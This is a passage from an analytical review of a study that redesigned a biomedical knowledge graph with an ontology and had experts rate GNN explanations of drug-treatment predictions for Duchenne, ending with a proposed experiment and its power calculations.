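None of the differences is significant, but the intervals are very wide. For soundness, the data are compatible with the redesign making the explanations anywhere from almost three points worse to nearly one point better on a five-point scale. With five ratings per graph and this much disagreement between experts, a difference would have to be at least about 2.4 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

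Individual respondents also had a large influence on the averages. One expert gave an explanation from the redesigned graph the lowest rating on all four aspects. Without this expert, the redesigned graph's average for soundness rises from 2.80 to 3.25, its clarity is nearly equal to the other graph's (2.75 against 2.80), and its completeness is higher (3.25 against 2.60).

The two groups of experts also differed. Those who rated the original graph's explanations had 14.4 years of experience on average, and all five did research on Duchenne. The others averaged 4.6 years, and three of the five worked on Duchenne. More experienced people may be stricter, or they may find a complicated graph easier to follow, so this difference could bias the comparison in either direction.

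The questionnaire measured only plausibility. Zwart deliberately redefined fidelity from agreement with the model to agreement with how the user would explain the prediction.

### What the experts missed

The experts' comments are more informative than their average scores. Participants in both groups had trouble reading the graphs, and one said the written description made them harder to read. Another didn't understand the label *DISO*, which the original graph used for diseases and symptoms together. The redesign replaced it with *disease* and *phenotype*, which probably solved that problem.

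Other complaints were about missing facts. One expert wanted to know whether neratinib inhibits or stimulates its target, and whether the interactions in the explanation take place in brain areas related to language. The same expert asked whether anyone had tested the drug in children, since Duchenne is a childhood disease, and pointed out that muscle spasms are a side effect.

The redesign could not have provided answers to these questions, because it reorganised the existing facts and corrected their types but added no data on direction of effect, tissue or side effects. A foundational ontology can help a designer notice that a treatment involves a patient group or that an interaction has a location, but someone still has to find the data. Zwart's test therefore provides little evidence about graphs that contain more of the context experts ask for.

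Zwart concludes that how explanations are presented needs as much attention as their concepts. *Improving Knowledge Graph Understanding with Contextual Views* (2025) evaluated a browser that shows a graph in views based on its schema. People completed tasks faster and more accurately with the browser than without it. If presentation alone can make this difference, a study comparing two graph designs has to present both in the same way.

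### What later studies add

*Restructuring knowledge graphs with conceptual models* (Bernabé, Zwart and colleagues, 2025) continues this work, again using OntoUML. It compares a graph neural network trained on public graphs with the same network trained on restructured versions. Accuracy and error were similar, but predictions varied less from run to run on the restructured graphs. The abstract contains no results on explanations. Bernabé (2025) presents the same gain in consistency as a key finding of the doctoral thesis *Advancing FAIR practices in biomedical research*, which is more broadly about making research data easier to find and reuse.

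More consistent predictions are better worth explaining, but consistency doesn't make the explanations themselves more faithful or easier to understand.

No later study appears to have redesigned a graph and had people rate the explanations from both versions. The closest is the study that introduced rd-explainer, in which Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues report that the graph's structure affects explainability. However, their two graphs differed in how much they contained rather than in how they represented the same facts. Silva and colleagues designed the cancer graph ECKO on the view that a rich layer of ontologies supplies biologically relevant paths for explanations. Testing this would require a version of ECKO without that layer.

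In *Impact of Knowledge Graph Representations on Question Answering with Language Models*, Henselmann, Dorsch and Harth varied the design of a knowledge graph while keeping the knowledge the same. The graph covered companies in the semiconductor industry, and a language model had to answer 58 questions by looking up entities and writing database queries. Its F1 score ranged from 17.6% to 44.5% depending on the graph's design.

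About half of that gain came from showing the model more of the triples around each entity, which raised the score to 31.7%. Adding shortcuts raised it to 40.2%, and then adding inverse links raised it to 44.5%. A shortcut directly links two things that are otherwise connected only through other nodes. For example, the graph recorded each delivery relationship between companies as an intermediate node, and the shortcut *has supplier* linked the two companies directly. On questions about suppliers, shortcuts alone raised the score from 3.6% to 25.9%. On questions about companies' financial figures, which also used intermediate nodes but had no shortcuts, the score stayed at about 4–5%.

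These scores measure answers, not explanations, and a language model that reads the graph works differently from GraphSAGE. Still, the result suggests that a designer could repair Zwart's redesign by keeping the gene products and also linking each drug directly to its target gene, as in the hybrid design of Weikum and colleagues.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would change the design of the graph and keep everything else the same. The main steps are as follows.

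1. **Build both graphs from the same data.** Zwart downloaded the Monarch data for the original graph on 20 February 2023 and for the redesigned one on 8 March, using different programs. The original graph ended up with 202 drugs and the redesigned one with 291. A program should instead convert one download into both versions, so that each fact in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. **Choose a model that uses the labels.** The researchers should first merge all relations into one and check how well the model predicts treatments. If the score stays the same, they need another model, because the labels can't influence its reasons. Both graphs should then get the same amount of tuning and the same number of runs.
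3. **Explain the same predictions.** The researchers should select drug–symptom pairs that the model predicts on both graphs. Half should be known treatments that they had hidden during training, and half should be drugs that the medical literature advises against for that symptom, so that accepting everything brings no advantage.
4. **Set the rules for the explainer in advance.** Each prediction should get the same number of GNNExplainer runs, whether or not a connected path appears, and the length limit should count facts rather than triples. Otherwise the gene products would use up space in the explanation without adding a fact.
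5. **Test faithfulness by computer.** Each explanation should go through the removal test, with random facts about the same drug as a control.
6. **Ask experts to make decisions.** They would judge whether each drug is worth testing, then rate the explanation. All explanations should have the same layout and wording style. *Context-KG* (2026), a study of a visualisation tool with 15 participants, took a similar precaution by giving the compared tools equivalent queries, so that only the display differed.

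The number of experts needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Zwart's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The table below shows roughly how many experts would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between an expert's two ratings.

| True difference | Separate groups, one rating per expert | Each expert rates both versions of one explanation |
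|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 experts per graph | 14 experts in all |
| 0.5 points | 92 experts per graph | 48 experts in all |

These numbers hold only if every prediction benefits equally from the redesign, which is unlikely. Suppose the benefit varies between predictions with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With two predictions, the average benefit has a standard error of 0.8/√2 = 0.57 points, which is more than the half point the study is meant to detect. Adding experts does not reduce this error, but using 40 predictions reduces it to 0.13 points.

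A practical design would therefore have 36 experts and 40 predictions. Each expert would judge 20 predictions, ten with explanations from each graph, and never see the same prediction twice. A random draw would decide who sees which version, with experienced and less experienced experts spread evenly. Each prediction would get 18 judgements, nine per graph. If the benefit also varies between experts by 0.5 points, and the remaining noise in a single rating is about 0.85 points, this design would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference.

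The same 36 experts would make 360 decisions per graph, about enough to detect a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 70%, which takes 356 per graph if the decisions are independent. Decisions by the same person are not fully independent, so the study would need a few more experts. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of predictions that disappear in the removal test also takes about 356 predictions per graph, but this test needs only computing time.

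The researchers should choose one main measure beforehand, preferably the share of correct decisions. Testing all four of Zwart's aspects with a correction for multiple tests would take about 40% more experts.

With these numbers, equal average ratings would also be informative, because the 95% interval would reach only about a third of a point in either direction, which would rule out a half-point benefit. If the ratings rose but the removal test showed no change, the redesign would have made the explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.
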